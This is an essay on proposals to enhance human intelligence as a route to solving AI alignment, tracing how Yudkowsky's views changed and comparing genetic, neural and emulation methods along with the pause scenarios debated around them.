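In the 1990s Yudkowsky saw the speed at which AI could improve itself as a reason to build it before enhancing humans. He later came to think that this speed was a reason to stop AI research and use the time to enhance people who might work out how to set a machine's goals.

### Speed as a reason for caution

Yudkowsky (2006) had moved only partway toward proposing enhancement as a safety measure when he drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a book published in 2008. The essay compares people and machines by how well each can improve itself. In 1998 he had used this contrast to explain why a seed AI would succeed, and he now used it to explain why AI could be dangerous.

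He did not yet propose a halt. The essay sorts plans by how many people have to cooperate. A small group can speed up a technology it wants. Slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting it takes practically everyone, which he considered impossible. He therefore thought the practical course was to speed up work on Friendly AI.

Bostrom discussed enhancement at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary from October 2014, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived. One method was iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single human generation. He expected much less from brain-computer links, because implants endanger health and can't easily outperform the senses, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

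Even so, most of the routes would probably end in machine superintelligence, because an enhanced population would be better at research, including on AI. Bostrom thought enhancement might still matter a lot. One member of the reading group suggested that it might because greatly enhanced people could perhaps solve the problem of AI risk, if humanity lasted until they grew up. That reader didn't want to divert any of the little money then going to AI risk, though, and another pointed out that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

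### People who start with human motives

By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down advanced AI research, but he didn't think extra time would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals its makers would endorse and making sure it keeps them. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary researchers with a hundred years would end up with a community that "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone".

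*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online companion, explains what enhancement could add. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who thought they had learned to turn lead into gold, but warn that a similar mistake about superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

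They want researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it wouldn't. Yudkowsky had wanted much the same from his Zetetics, and his misplaced trust in his own 1997 design shows why these abilities might be needed.

AI companies hope to have AIs do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They argue that people come "pre-aligned", because a somewhat smarter person would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else.

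Ordinary people couldn't fully check an enhanced researcher's answer either, so the plan relies on trusting the researcher's motives. Engineers can copy an AI, restart it and test it thousands of times, which nobody would allow with a person. The case for enhancing people is therefore strong only if engineers learn less about an AI's motives from these tests than colleagues can learn about one another's. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is true. They still think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, and recommend choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

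A commenter under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* doubted that someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that the person would only have to design an AI with the right motives, which wouldn't need controlling. But the second commenter also wondered whether enhancement was necessary. If the main problem is overconfidence, an organisation might correct it by requiring certainty before going ahead. This would be much quicker than raising a generation of geniuses, though the organisation would still have to judge when it was certain.

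In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page seeking help from biotechnologists, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that enhanced people might be useful even if they never solved alignment. They might write better treaties, for example. If they also greatly sped up progress in medicine and technology, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work, and recommend investing in other approaches too.

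### What Yudkowsky kept and what he reversed

The new plan keeps most of the old comparison between people and machines. Yudkowsky still expects an AI to surpass any enhanced person. According to the companion, enhancement would not protect against an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and would lose a race against the AI companies. He and Soares therefore want the companies shut down first.

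He also still wants enhanced people mainly so that they can design an AI, as he did in 1999. The plan avoids his old objection that human minds are too messy to redesign, because the researchers would need only a modest improvement, not superintelligence.

Once he stopped expecting a machine to find the right goals by reasoning, he came to see human motives as the best available starting point, as den Otter had argued all along.

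He also reversed his position on waiting. His plan now requires delaying AI for at least as long as den Otter's did. AI has replaced nanotechnology as the danger that sets the deadline, so finishing AI sooner no longer solves the problem.

### Ways to make people smarter

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) compared methods for raising human intelligence in his 2024 post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has. He doesn't propose going further, because larger changes to how humans develop would add risk.

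| Method | What it might offer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes in adults' brain cells | 2 or 3 standard deviations at best | Reaching the cells, and damage to their DNA |
| Selecting or editing genes before a child develops | More than 3.3 standard deviations | Preparing the altered cell to develop normally |
| Wiring distant parts of one brain together | Faster communication within the brain | Implants have under 10,000 connections; a large effect probably needs over a million |
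| Wiring two brains together | Some of the benefit of thinking with two brains | It may not improve the hardest kinds of thinking |
| Transplanting over 100 million neurons | More brain tissue | Growing good neurons and getting them to integrate |
| Emulating a brain in software | A mind that engineers can speed up, copy and inspect | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons |

He gave rough numbers for the methods in a summary table but told readers he had made the numbers up. He dismissed drugs, brain training and ordinary brain-computer links as too weak. Programmers don't know how to write code that would do something useful with a brain's signals. Dertouzos told Bradbury much the same in 1999.

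tsvibt calls the second method "the way that will work", and it is the only one for which he shows a calculation. Genetic scores already explain about 12% of the variation in IQ. That is a little more than one ninth, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least the square root of one ninth, or one third. If a laboratory produced a cell whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain would be:

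10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

3.3 × 15 ≈ 50 IQ points

This is less than half of what he wants. With the same selection, a gain of seven standard deviations would require a correlation of 0.7, so the score would have to explain about half the variation in IQ. Parents who were already far above average would need less. The estimate also assumes that the effects of thousands of genes keep adding up well outside the observed range.

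He thinks the selection might take a few months and cost roughly $100,000, if researchers learned to make cultured cells go through meiosis, the shuffling of genes that normally produces eggs and sperm. The main bottleneck is that an egg or embryo carries epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks that control which genes are active, and nobody yet knows how to give an altered cell the right ones. The child would then have to grow up, which is the same delay Yudkowsky faced when he considered surgery on infants.

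Editing adults' genes would avoid this delay but produce a smaller gain, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the brain's best periods for learning have passed. In a 2026 discussion, kman, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal this entry draws on, said the proposal had been "very overly optimistic" and would not work without big breakthroughs in editing and delivery.

### The Extropians debate again

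Vita-More's Human+ AI Project dates an online meeting between More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky to 9 January 2026. By then, two of them had partly exchanged positions. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the event, reports that More, who had preferred enhancement in 1999, now warned of the harm of blocking AI. He argued that everyone is dying of ageing and that AI might be able to prevent this. He also thought that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce a ban.

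Yudkowsky said he had "some hope" for human augmentation. He argued that many people start out friendly and that one can tell whether an enhancement has made them smarter, but that getting a young AI to give the right answers doesn't show whether it will be friendly once it is much more intelligent than its makers. The distinction is reasonable for small changes, because friends and colleagues have known the person for years. It gets weaker as the changes get larger, and weaker still for someone altered before birth, who has no earlier self to compare with.

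Sandberg has long favoured brain emulation, and argued that cheaper computing was making it more feasible. Yudkowsky was receptive, and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one member of the group, observe what happened, and proceed carefully until they could solve alignment or become superintelligent themselves. This resembles den Otter's plan for a group upload, which Yudkowsky had dismissed in 1999.

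tsvibt is more worried about emulation than about any other method. Deep brain structures that strongly influence what people value vary more in their cells than the cortex does, so they would be harder to model accurately. An emulation that was slightly wrong there might think well and want the wrong things. Even a partial success could give AI researchers a major advance, and software has no skull to limit its growth. An upload therefore has some of the dangers that make Yudkowsky afraid of AI, along with the speed and copying that once made him prefer it.

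Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky still doubted that people could stay safe by merging with AI or using it to improve their own thinking. This is compatible with his hope for augmentation if he meant changes to the brain itself, because merging would require an AI that people could already trust.

### What to do with a long pause

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay would be too short for genetic enhancement, because a child born in 2027 would be about thirteen in 2040. *AI 2040* also outlines, more briefly, an alternative called Plan S, with a much longer pause of perhaps more than 25 years.

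A reader asked why even Plan S didn't include enhancement. A co-author of the scenario replied that enhancement was only one way to prepare, alongside better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors, and that it could backfire. For example, enhanced children might grow up to race towards superintelligence faster than anyone else. Early brain implants might make people slightly insane, and a million of them might then try to build AI in their basements.

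The reader thought these other preparations were much weaker, and argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people would probably never understand the danger, so raising it by the same amount might reveal options that nobody can see now. The reader therefore wanted humanity to use the extra time for enhancement. The author had been thinking of a few exceptional people. He answered that raising everyone's IQ by that much would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, because most parents would wait to see how the first children turned out. He thought it very unlikely even after 60 years.

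Neither version fits easily into a pause. A small enhanced group could be ready sooner, but it would do little to improve public understanding of the danger. Enhancing the whole population might improve that understanding, but only after governments had kept an agreement for two generations.

Another participant proposed making the pause harder to break by destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, giving them time to negotiate another. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A, but saw a risk that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would be much more powerful in a world with few other chips. Destroying factories also wouldn't stop researchers from publishing better algorithms, which might eventually let them use far fewer chips.

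### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defended enhancement with what Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord call the reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, he argued, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. More intelligence should therefore make the world safer.

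The first step is doubtful. People with less ability would understand the danger less well, but they would also take longer to build the dangerous machine and might never build it. The test can't show which effect is larger. A sudden change in ability could also be harmful, even if a higher level would eventually be safer, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are.

tsvibt has a better argument from the difficulty of the two tasks. Almost anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. Similarly, an AI that does enormous harm should be easier to build than one that does enormous good, so the good outcome needs more new ideas. AI developers can also learn from one failed attempt after another, whereas alignment researchers may have to get a superintelligence right the first time. If enhancement mainly helps people think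 of difficult ideas, it should help alignment most.

His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the opposing arguments, not all of which he believes. Like alignment, exploratory AI research depends on difficult ideas, and far more people work on it. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, by officials who would mostly not be enhanced. Enhancement might therefore speed up AI research more than it speeds up efforts to restrain it. Companies might also hurry to finish before the enhanced children grew up and stopped them.

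Enhancement might not help even if it sped up AI research and alignment research equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace researchers need 30 years to build a superintelligence and 60 years to solve alignment. If enhancement doubles the pace of both, superintelligence takes 15 years and alignment 30. An unaligned superintelligence still comes first, and 15 years sooner. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than twice as much as AI research, unless a ban held AI research back.

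tsvibt hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger for themselves and stop. If many people who were plainly more capable than the researchers also said that AI was too dangerous to build, the researchers might find it harder to carry on. The author of *AI 2040* was not persuaded, because many of the people now racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs. The sequel concedes that money and status continue to draw people into the field despite years of warnings.

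It also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since tsvibt thinks restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team working in a well-designed institution. Such a team might still exist under open access, but AI companies could hire enhanced people too.
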